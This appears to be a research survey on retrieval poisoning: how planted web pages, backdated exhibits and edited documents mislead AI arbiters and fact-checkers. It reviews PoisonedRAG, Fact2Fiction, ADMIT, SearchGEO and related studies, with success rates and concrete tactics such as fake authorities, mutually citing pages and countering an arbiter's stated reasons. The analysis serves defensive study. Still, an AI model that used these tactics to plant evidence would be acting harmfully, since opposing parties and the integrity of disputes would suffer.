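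Planting more posts increases citations, but less than proportionally. In another experiment, a topic with 20 articles on one platform received 128 citations across the ten systems, compared with 24 for a topic with a single article. Each number of articles was tested on a different invented topic, so the topics may account for some of the difference. Platform choice seems to matter more. In five matched comparisons, one article on a site that AI systems often cite always appeared before a matching article on a site they seldom cite, and the seldom-cited site needed at least 20 posts before any appeared. The ten systems also shared few of their most-cited sites, so a campaign that reaches one arbiter may miss another that uses a different search service.

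Bulk posting leaves more evidence than a single page does. The vendor's 13 posts came from accounts that had promoted unrelated businesses before. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for such abrupt changes of subject, near-identical texts on different platforms, and posts published within minutes of each other. None of these signs proves that somebody paid for the posts, and the researchers have not tested how many honest pages these checks would flag.

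Germain found companies planting sources on more serious subjects than hot dogs. In the interview with Scientific American, he describes chatbot answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the company had put online. He also mentions research in which ChatGPT was asked about the best product of some kind and, in roughly 44% of cases, cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. Futurism reports that the search consultant Lily Ray, who had tipped Germain off, told the BBC that chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago.

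Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026, Google added a sentence to its documentation saying that its spam policies cover AI answers in its search results (PPC Land, 2026). Google described this as a clarification of rules it already enforced (Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). The current policy counts attempts to manipulate those answers as spam, along with pages mass-produced for ranking and expired domains bought for the same purpose. Google may rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results.

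This gives an arbiter that uses Google's search some protection against the cruder campaigns. It helps less against a handful of plausible pages about one roofing product, which are hard to tell from a trade blog. The policy's section on borrowing another site's reputation explicitly exempts press-release services and forums, which have plenty of honest uses but are also where a disputant would naturally publish.

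### Adding the material to the record

A record-only arbiter sees these pages only if a party submits them, but the parties write or choose everything it does see. In research on *retrieval poisoning*, which means adding misleading documents to the collection a model retrieves from, experimenters often assume that the attacker can write directly to that collection. Liu and colleagues consider this a demanding assumption on the open web. In an arbitration it normally holds, because each side is entitled to put documents into the file.

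A disputant can misuse this right by writing a document after the event and backdating it. Suppose the roofer's foreman fills in a day sheet in June, when the claim arrives, and dates it 3 March. This takes him ten minutes, and he can do it the night before the filing deadline. Honest documents, such as witness statements, can also be written after the event, but a witness statement gives its real date and the name of someone the other side can challenge.

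Courts have long dealt with backdated documents. In *COPA v Wright* (2024), the English High Court found that Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, had forged a large number of documents to support his claim to have invented Bitcoin. The forgeries failed largely because forensic experts could examine the files for signs of later editing. In a documents-only case with $50,000 at stake, neither side is likely to pay for that. A scan of the foreman's sheet would show when somebody scanned it, but not when he wrote it. Checking the sheet against other records, such as the supplier's invoices for the coating, would be cheaper and might work better.

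Parties can also submit far more than anyone can read. Since 1980, the US federal rules of civil procedure have required a party that hands over documents to keep them in their usual order or sort them by request. The drafters added this rule after hearing that some litigants deliberately mixed important documents with others to hide their significance from human opponents. An AI arbiter can read thousands of pages without getting tired, so length alone may be less of a problem. But if it retrieves only the passages that best match its question, a party's ten near-identical statements about the second coat could make up most of what it retrieves, and it might not read the one invoice that contradicts them. This risk is inferred from how retrieval works, not from an actual arbitration.

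A source planted in the record is the easiest to trace, because the arbiter knows who submitted it and the other side normally receives a copy. The party also risks a penalty if a forgery is proven, which someone posting anonymously on a forum may never face. The record therefore suits a party who expects the other side to be unable to check the source, as with the day sheet. A party who doesn't want their name attached to the claim is better served by planting it on the web.

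### What has happened in real disputes

Backdated documents and bulk disclosure are established problems in litigation, although the examples above involved human judges and lawyers. For the open web, the concern is extrapolated from cases outside arbitration. Germain was testing chatbots, the two research teams used harmless inventions, and the companies that buy GEO mostly want customers. The Myrnohrad edit comes closest to a legal dispute, because people won and lost money over a contested fact, but a betting site's rule decided the outcome. The extrapolation to a homeowner who plants web sources for an arbitration is small, since the method, price and delay would be much the same.

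Such a case would also be hard to recognise. Liu and colleagues point out that an AI answer usually shows only the address of the page it cites, not who owned the account, who paid or why. If the homeowner bought 13 posts about membranes cracking in frost, the roofer would see at most a link to one of them.

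## How easily do planted documents mislead automated fact-checkers?

A planted page affects a dispute only if the arbiter's search finds it and its content then changes the verdict. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Meeting one can make it harder to meet the other. If the roofer published a page that repeated "Does this membrane crack in frost?" fifty times, it would match the question very closely but give the arbiter no reason to prefer either answer. A story about a roof that survived a Norwegian winter might persuade the arbiter, but a search for "frost cracks" could miss the story if it didn't contain those words.

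Most experiments on retrieval poisoning report an *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the planted material produces the answer the attacker wanted. The main results below range from 21% to 97%. Much of the difference comes from how much genuine evidence the model could read alongside the planted text.

### From invented news to PoisonedRAG

Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, tested three fact-checkers that looked up claims in Wikipedia. They had Grover, a language model trained on news, write ten articles for each claim, using the claim as the headline. When they added these articles to the Wikipedia collection, one fact-checker's accuracy fell from 73% to 29%. Its accuracy still fell to 35% when that fact-checker could retrieve only one planted sentence per claim.

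Planted documents did the most damage where nothing contradicted them. The same system's accuracy fell from 74% to 40% on claims that Wikipedia refuted, and from 72% to 18% on claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted. Du and colleagues connect this with data voids, which are topics on which searches find little reliable information. Claims about an obscure roofing product would be vulnerable for the same reason.

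Adding about 74 million real news documents instead of the invented articles lowered the system's score by less than three points. Few of those documents addressed the claims directly, so they did far less harm than a handful of passages written for one claim. Paid online workers identified only 24% of the invented passages, and about half of the passages they flagged were genuine.

The researchers considered it unrealistic to give Grover the exact wording of each claim, which it copied into an article in about 20% of cases. Having the exact wording is more realistic in a dispute, because each party has either written the claim or received a copy.

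*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) distinguishes planting false evidence from camouflaging true evidence, which means altering a genuine passage so that the system no longer finds it or interprets it correctly. Camouflage worked only when the altered passage replaced the original, and adding it alongside the original had almost no effect. Planting worked in both cases. False sentences reduced accuracy on false claims from 71% to 51% when added to the original evidence, and to 49% when they replaced it. The difference matters because a disputant can usually publish a new page but can't delete the manufacturer's page.

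Abdelnabi and Fritz had less success in discrediting true claims. In one example, the system read three planted sentences that named the wrong film studio but still accepted the claim, which named the right one. They suspected that the models looked for any sentence that agreed with the claim and ignored those that contradicted it. If an arbiter did this, its verdict could depend on how it worded the claim. Checking "the membrane cracks in frost" would favour pages planted by the homeowner, while checking "the membrane withstands frost" would favour the roofer's. These early tests used small models trained for a single task. Current language models handle contradictions better, but checking both versions takes little extra work.

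PoisonedRAG then showed how to meet both conditions with very little effort. Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two parts:

P = S ⊕ I

Each planted text combines a short passage that makes the false answer sound true with text that resembles the question. A planter who knows nothing about the search program can use the question itself as the second part. The researchers planted five such texts for each of 100 general-knowledge questions in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2 model answered each question after reading the top five search results.

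| What they planted | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false account alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false account | 96% | 97% |

The first row shows that getting a planted document found is useless if the document lacks a persuasive account. The second row shows that a persuasive account may do fairly well without special wording to help the search find it. In another collection, such an account did as well as the combined text because the search found it anyway.

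In the test that produced the 97% figure, the model read only five passages, and nearly all of them were planted. This happened even though the collection held 2.7 million texts and just five were planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG is effective only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. An arbiter would often have at least one genuine page to set against the false ones.

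### Fact2Fiction and systems that ask sub-questions

A PoisonedRAG text addresses the main claim, whereas DEFAME and InFact break a claim into smaller questions and search for each, which makes them harder to mislead. He and colleagues give the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted passage might quote friends of Connery who confirm the letter. But the fact-checker also searches for who first published the story. The passage doesn't cover that, so the search finds genuine evidence that the story came from Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple.

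Fact2Fiction, a method by He and colleagues, imitates this process. A language model guesses the sub-questions, plans false answers that are consistent with each other, and writes short passages to support them. It also uses the reasons the fact-checker gave when it first judged the claim.

The researchers tested it on claims from AVeriTeC, each with its own collection of genuine items, about 823 on average. For each system, they kept only the claims it had correctly judged supported or refuted before any planting, which left 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. At a planting rate of 1%, they added roughly eight passages per claim, each at most about 30 words long. The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped from supported to refuted or the reverse. The "simple" system searches for the whole claim without splitting it.

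| Planting rate and method | Simple system | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, PoisonedRAG | 42.4% | 33.5% | 35.8% |
| 1%, Fact2Fiction | 43.4% | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| 8%, PoisonedRAG | 57.4% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
| 8%, Fact2Fiction | 65.7% | 63.6% | 59.9% |

Sub-questions clearly help against PoisonedRAG, especially at the higher rate, but they give little or no protection against a planter who has prepared an answer to each. In the roof case, a crude planter would publish three pages saying that the membrane never cracks. A better-prepared one would also cover the test method, the 2022 reformulation and why some owners complained.

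At the 1% rate, planted passages made up 65% of what DEFAME retrieved but only 25% of what InFact retrieved, yet InFact's verdicts flipped slightly more often. The argument about outnumbering may still hold, because much of what a search retrieves is genuine but irrelevant. Planted passages could therefore outnumber the passages that answer the question correctly even when they make up only a quarter of the material.

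The roofer wins if the frost question stays in doubt, so planted documents can help the roofer without reversing the verdict. Under Fact2Fiction's attack at the 1% rate, DEFAME gave the wrong verdict on 55.8% of the claims and InFact on 65.3%, counting wrong verdicts of "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence".

### How published reasons help the planter

A fact-checker's explanation shows which evidence its verdict rested on. One system rejected a claim that a New Zealand food bill banned gardening, explaining that the bill left people free to grow food for themselves and trade it. An ordinary planted answer would say that the bill restricts gardening. Fact2Fiction instead planned an answer about strict registration rules for sharing and trading food, to counter the reason the system had given.

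He and colleagues disabled parts of the method to see what the reasons contributed. When the reasons were not used to write the false answers, the success rate at 1% planting fell only from 42.4% to 40.9% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 43.4% on InFact. It fell further, to 34.6% and 33.6%, when they were not used to choose which sub-questions got the most passages. The reasons therefore helped more with deciding where to concentrate a few passages than with deciding what to write. At 8% planting, where there were enough passages to cover everything, the loss was only three or four points.

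In a dispute, the risk depends on when the parties see the reasons. If the arbiter states in a draft decision that it relied mainly on one laboratory report, and the roofer can still submit or publish material, the roofer knows what to contradict. Reasons that arrive with a final award can't help the roofer in that case, though they might help the same company in its next one. Fact2Fiction used reasons given by the system it then misled. A party who can't question the arbiter in advance would have to practise on a different system, which may rely on other evidence. Withholding reasons altogether would be a poor defence, because the losing side needs them to find out whether planted evidence decided the case.

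### How far the Fact2Fiction results carry over

The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, both to write the passages and to check the claims. He and colleagues describe the method's effectiveness as independent of the model, but their figures vary a good deal between models. When DEFAME ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or on DeepSeek-V3, the attack's success rate at 1% planting was only 24 to 26%. Planting worked better when a stronger model wrote the passages. Those written by DeepSeek-V3 flipped 50.9% of the verdicts of DEFAME running on GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may therefore improve both the checking and the planting, and these results don't show which improves faster.

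The selection of claims probably inflates the rates somewhat. The researchers used only claims that the systems had first judged correctly, and they ran the models at a setting that allows answers to vary, so any random change of verdict on a second run counted as a failure. At the 1% rate, passages that merely restated a false claim, or declared a true one false, flipped 17.8% of DEFAME's verdicts, and some of those flips may have been random. The gap between Fact2Fiction and PoisonedRAG is less affected because both were tested on the same claims.

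He and colleagues inserted the passages directly into the collection, which is the greatest difference from an arbiter searching the open web. The passages had to match the search queries, but they didn't have to get into a search engine's index or compete with sites it already ranked highly.

### One false passage among genuine ones

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, tested whether planted passages can mislead a fact-checking model that also reads good evidence. The planter collects material on the claim from the web, tests a false passage alongside it on their own fact-checking model, and has a language model revise the passage if the verdict doesn't change. In a test on 100 claims, 41% needed no revision and 65% succeeded within five rounds, at an average cost of about 1.3 cents per successful passage.

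They report an average success rate of 86%. Their tests with ten retrieved passages are more useful here, because at least half of what the model read was genuine. The results below are for GPT-4o on 100 claims per subject.

| Passages planted, with ten retrieved | General knowledge | Health | Science | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 21% | 48% | 40% |
| 3 | 59% | 54% | 72% | 57% |
| 5 | 63% | 59% | 82% | 67% |

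A single planted passage among ten flipped between a fifth and a half of the verdicts. These rates count only full reversals, not changes to "not enough information". When half the passages were planted, models built to reason at length did no better than ordinary commercial ones; they were misled 67% of the time, compared with 65%. Wu and colleagues also misled agents that searched the collection repeatedly.

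The fact-checkers in the experiment saw only the text of each passage, whereas an arbiter would normally also see where it was published. According to one planted passage, a Reuters investigation found that another man had performed all of Leonardo DiCaprio's scenes in *The Wolf of Wall Street*. An arbiter could see that the passage wasn't on Reuters' website, and could look there for the original. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems use the publisher and date to judge credibility. The models sometimes expressed doubts about the evidence while giving the false verdict, so a human reviewer who read their reasons might have caught some of the errors.

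Planted text can also get round genuine evidence by acknowledging it and then presenting it as out of date. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) plants one document per question, written as an update. In its example, the question is who played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The planted document says that older cast lists name Greg Wise, then claims that newly catalogued contracts corrected the error and that several archives now credit Hugh Grant. A roofer could similarly publish a page that accepts every complaint about frost and says that a new formula has since solved the problem. The arbiter might then discount genuine complaints as old news.

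With four small models, the method succeeded on 86 to 91% of questions from one benchmark, 74 to 80% from another and 61 to 63% from a third. The first two tests were unusually easy for the attacker. Lu and colleagues cut collections of millions of documents to fewer than 130 genuine passages for the first benchmark and 200 for the second, then added 100 planted passages to each. Nearly half of the passages the models retrieved were planted. The third benchmark had 9,139 genuine passages and the lowest success rate, but its questions were also different, which may account for some of the gap.

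Their results also suggest that a planted document's content matters more than whether it ranks first in the search. On the first benchmark, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG, but PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 30 to 46% of them. The ranking figures are only a rough guide because they include documents planted for other questions.

### Edited documents and newer models

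The roofer might do better to alter a real data sheet than to write a false page from scratch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, compared these approaches in a benchmark of 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, health, history and everyday life. Each fact-checking method read three documents per claim, and the researchers replaced none, one, two or all of them with misleading ones of four kinds:

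- **Invented passages:** fluent text that steers the model towards the wrong verdict.
- **PoisonedRAG-style passages:** text written to support a chosen false verdict.
- **Edited documents:** real news or official material with a decisive name, number, date or cause changed.
- **Inserted instructions:** supposed official documents that tell the model to ignore other evidence.

The tests used GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are much newer than the models in the earlier experiments. Each model used four checking methods, ranging from a single judgement to multi-stage procedures. The table shows accuracy averaged over all eight combinations of model and method, calculated from the published results.

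| Misleading evidence | None replaced | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented passages | 51% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG-style passages | 51% | 32% | 28% | 12% |
| Edited documents | 51% | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| Inserted instructions | 51% | 41% | 33% | 15% |

Edited documents did the most damage on average. They keep the style and detail of the original and change only the fact that matters. An example would be changing "−10 °C" to "−20 °C" on a data sheet.

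Elaborate checking procedures didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.4, the accuracy of SAFE, which verifies individual facts separately, fell from 49.2% to 16.8% when one document in three was edited. The accuracy of RAFTS, which builds arguments for and against the claim before judging it, fell from 51.7% to 9.2%. Accuracy with a single direct judgement fell only from 50.2% to 38.7%. An arbiter that considers arguments on both sides is still vulnerable if both draw on the same false document.

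These accuracies make the methods look worse than they are, because a method had to choose the exact label out of six, including "mostly true" and "half true". Wang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives partial credit for near misses. On this score RAFTS fell from 82.5 to 61.4 in the same test, so many of its verdicts probably shifted part of the way rather than reversing. In a dispute, a shift from "true" to "half true" could still decide who has met the burden of proof.

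The benchmark replaces genuine documents with false ones instead of adding to them. A disputant can't delete other people's pages, but planted pages can have the same effect if they push genuine ones below the last result the arbiter opens. Because the benchmark has only three documents per claim, each replacement removes a third of the genuine evidence. If an arbiter read twenty pages, each replacement would remove only a twentieth.

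### Contaminated training evidence

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, contaminated only the evidence used to train a fact-checker, and had it retrieve from a clean collection when they tested it. They made 3.1% of one training collection and 7.4% of another misleading, and the fact-checker's F1 score fell by up to 46.9%, from 0.280 to 0.148. This drop doesn't measure the effect of retrieving misleading documents during a fact-check.

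The experiment therefore shows how training on bad evidence can mislead a system, but it provides little evidence about whether a newly published page would mislead an arbiter that is already trained. To exploit this weakness, the roofer would have to get false material into the developer's training data long before the homeowner's roof leaked. A large company with hundreds of similar disputes might have a reason to try, but an individual homeowner or small contractor would not.

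The size of the effect also depended a lot on the task. The largest drop came with six possible labels, while the largest with three labels was 15.2%. Both figures come from single training runs, but Qazi and colleagues found average drops of 48 to 50% on the six-label task when they ran a similar test five times to evaluate their filter, GLAD. The fact-checker was a small classifier called DeBERTa. A general-purpose language model not trained on the same examples might react very differently.

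### Winning a place in live search

A party who can't write directly into the index has to get past a search engine first. For a single page, the chance of success is roughly:

P(success) = P(arbiter reads the page) × P(verdict changes, if the arbiter reads it)

The experiments in this section mostly measure the second factor, because the researchers put the documents into the collection themselves. The best guide to the first is Guerra and colleagues' test, in which pages on an established site appeared in 38 to 78% of answers or source lists. A page must be found before it can mislead a fact-checker, so we can multiply this range by ADMIT's 21 to 48% for a single passage, which gives about 8 to 37%. This is only an illustration, since the two studies used different systems and questions, and a system may not have carefully read every page in its source list.

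The planter also doesn't know exactly what the arbiter will type, but the pleadings usually reveal the disputed facts, which makes the searches easier to guess. When He and colleagues reworded the claims after planting, Fact2Fiction's success rate at 1% fell only to 39.4% on both DEFAME and InFact. A party can also run likely searches on a public search engine to see whether the page appears, which gives it some of the feedback that the researchers had.

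The number of genuine pages competing with the planted ones makes the most difference. In the earlier example, there are four genuine pages about frost and three planted ones. If the ranking is no better than chance, planted pages would make up 43% of what the arbiter reads on average. That is within the range that misled the systems in these experiments, and the party would reach it without any access to the index. Planting three pages about last winter's temperatures would achieve far less, because many more genuine pages cover that subject.

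Parties can add documents directly to the file when an arbiter relies only on the record, so the rates measured by inserting text into a collection are more relevant to a thick case file than to the open web. However, the experiments included no opposing party, who in a dispute could read the file and reply.

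## What makes a language model believe a planted page?

A planted page might persuade an arbiter because it ranks high in the search results, appears to come from an official body, agrees with other pages, keeps turning up, or reads like a scientific report. Researchers test which of these cues matter by changing one at a time and counting how often the model's answer changes.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web passages on both sides of contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A model read one passage from each side and answered yes or no. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer matched the passage's side. The researchers then edited the passages to see what changed the win rate. Adding scientific references, more information or a neutral tone, all of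 which tend to impress human readers, helped no more than adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, and sometimes lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

Relevance therefore helps a planter twice, first in getting the page retrieved and then in getting the model to side with it.

The models in this test, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are old, and they saw no web addresses or publication dates, so they could not judge a passage by its publisher. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate single passages for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. These ratings were only weakly related to which passages won. An arbiter's account of how convincing it finds an exhibit may be a poor guide to how much the exhibit affects its decision.

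### Rank in the search results

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four small imitation internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The articles described invented laws, companies and events, so a model had to rely on what it read. Six OpenAI models answered 587 questions ten times each under normal conditions and ten times each with one false article as the top result of their first search. All the other articles stayed available, and the models could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds.

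One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a compliance review that didn't exist, and attributed the lower figure to an early draft of the law.

| Model | Correct answers without the false article | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
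| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

The models hardly searched more when the false article was there. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question without it and 6.61 with it. GPT-5's accuracy collapsed, but its stated confidence stayed high, as did that of the other models. On the penalty question, GPT-4o opened the false article, looked no further and gave the wrong figure with 90% confidence. Too little reading wasn't always the problem, since in some runs GPT-5 opened five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still chose $8.7 million.

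People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it, but the sample was only 50 questions from one of the four worlds. Shah and Ozgur had also warned the participants that some articles might be plausible but false, a slightly stronger warning than the models received. Each question came up in both conditions, so some participants may have remembered an earlier answer. Still, the result shows that the questions could be answered from the articles available.

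The experiment compared a false article in first place with no false article at all. It did not test one in fifth or tenth place, so the drop may have come more from the article's content than from its position. Shah and Ozgur themselves describe over-reliance on the top result as a hypothesis.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did vary the position of planted pages in the search results. In its test, SearchGEO, search agents answer 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. Pages promoting an invented product or service replace some of the ten search results, and the planting succeeds if the agent recommends the invention. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, three agreeing planted pages succeeded 77% of the time at the top or bottom of the results and 64% in the middle. The differences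 were not statistically significant, but with only about 44 questions per position, the test could easily miss a real difference of ten points.

A larger experiment also found that the position of planted documents in the search results made little difference. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search repeatedly and then write a long report, using two open-source systems with three models each. They gave the agents 100 research tasks and inserted documents supporting a false conclusion. The agents adopted that conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents came first in the results, 65.5% when they were spread out and 64.5% when they came last. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) used a simpler setting with a fixed set of documents, and also found no consistent difference between placing a planted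 document at the start, at the end or at a random point in the model's prompt.

The design of the search tool may explain part of the apparent conflict. In SearchGEO, each result included the page's text where available, so the agent could read the tenth result as easily as the first. Shah and Ozgur's agents saw only a title, a short extract and a domain name, and had to choose which articles to open. A high position could matter much more there, because agents are more likely to open a page that ranks high.

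A single false page at the top of the results can mislead a model, but a planter doesn't need the top position if the arbiter receives the text of all ten results. The roofer's aim is to get a page among those the arbiter reads. None of these experiments suggests that a page on the fifth screen of results would help.

Position may matter more when an agent is ranking the items in a list. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), agents ranked listings such as supplements and rental homes. Promoted listings did best at the top of the list the agents were given, and about as well in the middle as at the bottom.

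Timing had a much larger effect than rank in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The agents adopted the false material's conclusion in 40.5% of reports when it entered before the research began, 44.2% when it entered partway through, and 85.5% when it entered just before the agent wrote the report. An agent that reads the false material early goes on to read other sources that may contradict it. In the AAA's timetable the roofer files last, which might help the roofer if the arbiter processes each filing as it arrives, but would help less if the arbiter reads the complete file at once.

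### Apparent authority

In SearchGEO, Chen, Ren and colleagues compare six ways of planting false content by testing them on 13 models. Three of the methods hide the content from human readers or confine it to the extract shown in the search results. The other three use ordinary visible pages.

| What the planter did | Average success, 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hid an instruction to the agent in the page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
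| Hid a false factual statement in the page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Put the claim in the search extract, above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Planted one page with forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Planted three agreeing pages of different types | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Planted an authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions rarely worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, a hidden instruction to present a product as an established option succeeded in 2.3% of cases, while a hidden sentence about a made-up study of the product succeeded in 18.2%. Chen, Ren and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognise and refuse instructions from web pages. A made-up study contains no instruction to refuse, and the model makes the recommendation on its own.

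The forged authority in the fourth row might be a systematic review in a fake journal, with fabricated credentials and academic formatting. The researchers avoided impersonating real institutions, so no source familiar to the agent had endorsed the product. The roofer could similarly invent a Northern Institute for Roofing Materials, which would need a web address and a few pages of text.

Because such a page has a persuasive name, persuasive contents and a professional layout, SearchGEO can't separate their effects. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the name. They took fictional people, buildings and organisations and made pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's profession. The model had to choose between the two values, first without any sources and then with an invented source named for each table. The measure was the change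 in the probability that the model gave to the first answer:

source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

A result of 0.10, for instance, means naming the sources made answer A ten percentage points more likely. The facts were fictional and about equally plausible, and both tables looked alike, so little besides the source could explain the change.

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 7,440 such pairs. On average, the models ranked government bodies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers, and all preferred a named source to none. An individual's age, gender or academic title made only a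 small difference.

The models did not always favour the source they said was more credible. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences 195 times, and in 38 of those comparisons a model significantly favoured one source when asked directly and the other when resolving a conflict. A written policy from the arbiter on how it ranks sources would therefore need testing against its decisions.

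The same preference appears in longer research tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the document named a high-authority institution, 57.7% when it named a medium-authority one and 46.2% when it named a low-authority one. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which they tested separately, was far more selective, at 54%, 46% and 8%. Trusting institutions more than strangers usually helps a model, but the high-authority documents here were just as false as the others, and a planter chooses which kind of source to imitate.

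*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared forgeries built to look authoritative with genuine documents in which the researchers changed only the key fact. The larger models tested, including Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1, seldom adopted the changed facts but adopted the claims in the authoritative-looking forgeries far more often. Edited documents did the most damage in the GPE benchmark, but there they replaced the genuine ones, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues added theirs to the search results and left the originals in the collection.

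### Agreement and repetition

In SearchGEO, adding planted sources that seemed independent greatly increased the success rate. On Gemini 3 Flash, one false-consensus page succeeded in 39% of cases, two different pages in 55% and three in 77%. The pages imitated different kinds of source, such as an institution's report, a news article and a forum discussion, and did not cite one another. Planting two or three copies of the same institutional page succeeded about as often as planting one.

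This looks like reasonable behaviour that a planter can exploit. Three witnesses who reached the same view separately would deserve more weight than one. The agent took the pages' different formats as a sign that they were independent, but GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, had written all of them for the researchers, and they all promoted the same invented product.

Most models were even easier to mislead when the pages cited one another. The citations add no evidence, but this arrangement had the highest average success of the six. It worked at least as well as three unconnected pages on all ten models from companies other than Google. Chen, Ren and colleagues think most models need an authority to back up the agreement between the pages before they will recommend an unfamiliar product.

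Repetition had a very different effect in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. They set a government source, which the models normally favoured, against social media users, and presented the users' information in three ways.

| How the social media side appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
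| Two users named above a single copy | 6.2 points |

In the first two arrangements, all 13 models switched to the social media side. In the third they stayed with the government, even though two people now contradicted one agency. So repeating the text swayed the models much more than increasing the number of people who vouched for it. In the roof example, one neighbour's complaint pasted in twice would carry more weight than a sentence reporting that two neighbours had seen cracks.

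Repeated pages may have made no difference in SearchGEO because its task was quite different from Schuster and colleagues'. Their models had to choose immediately between two equally plausible values, with two copies supporting one value and a single table supporting the other, and couldn't reason step by step or look anything up. In SearchGEO, Gemini 3 Flash could search again, and it saw genuine results and familiar products alongside the copies.

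A change in probability is also a more sensitive measure than SearchGEO's success rate, which counts only recommendations. Three copies of a page might have moved Gemini 3 Flash towards the product without getting it recommended. The open models, which have between 3 and 72 billion parameters, also belong to an older generation.

Repetition can therefore sway a model that answers at once from a few short texts. An arbiter that retrieves five passages from a case file and gives an immediate verdict may work in much the same way. But this doesn't show that three copies of one press release will fool a search agent. The flat result in SearchGEO comes from one model and one kind of page, so it doesn't show that search agents in general ignore copies either.

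A disputant is most likely to reword one story, which a language model can do in seconds, and publish the versions under several names. Neither experiment tests this case directly. SearchGEO comes close because a single model wrote its three agreeing pages, and their success suggests that rewording is enough to make a model count copies as separate sources.

Planting more sources doesn't always help. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, open-source research agents adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports when one false document was planted. Three documents raised this only to 61.0%, and five did slightly worse than three. Some of the false conclusions were about methods or events that don't exist, so there may have been no genuine page with a rival answer, and one document could be enough. In SearchGEO, by contrast, an invented product had to displace real ones that the agent could find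 or already knew.

Gemini Deep Research behaved more like Gemini 3 Flash, adopting the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The researchers couldn't insert pages into its web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for a user's own material and left web search on. This resembles a party submitting exhibits to an arbiter much more than it resembles planting pages on the web. In those reports, the system accepted the false conclusion even though it could also search genuine web pages.

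### Style, and where the claim turns up

Wan and colleagues found that references and a neutral tone made little difference, but the style of the whole document strongly affected the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested. Zhu and colleagues wrote up each false conclusion as a research paper, a blog post, a news article and a social media post. The agents adopted the conclusion in 61.0% of reports with the paper, 53.0% with the blog post, 44.0% with the news article and 37.5% with the social media post. The paper was the most effective and the social media post the least effective for all six combinations of system and model, and the four styles ranked in the same order for Gemini Deep Research.

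Newer models may respond more to scholarly presentation. The experiments also differed, since Wan and colleagues altered features of existing web passages, while Zhu and colleagues rewrote entire documents. A paper normally includes methods, measurements and results, so some of its advantage may come from added detail instead of its appearance. The distinction hardly matters to a planter, because a language model can supply both. A roofer can ask one to write a page about frost in the form of a laboratory report, with a test temperature, a sample size and a table of results.

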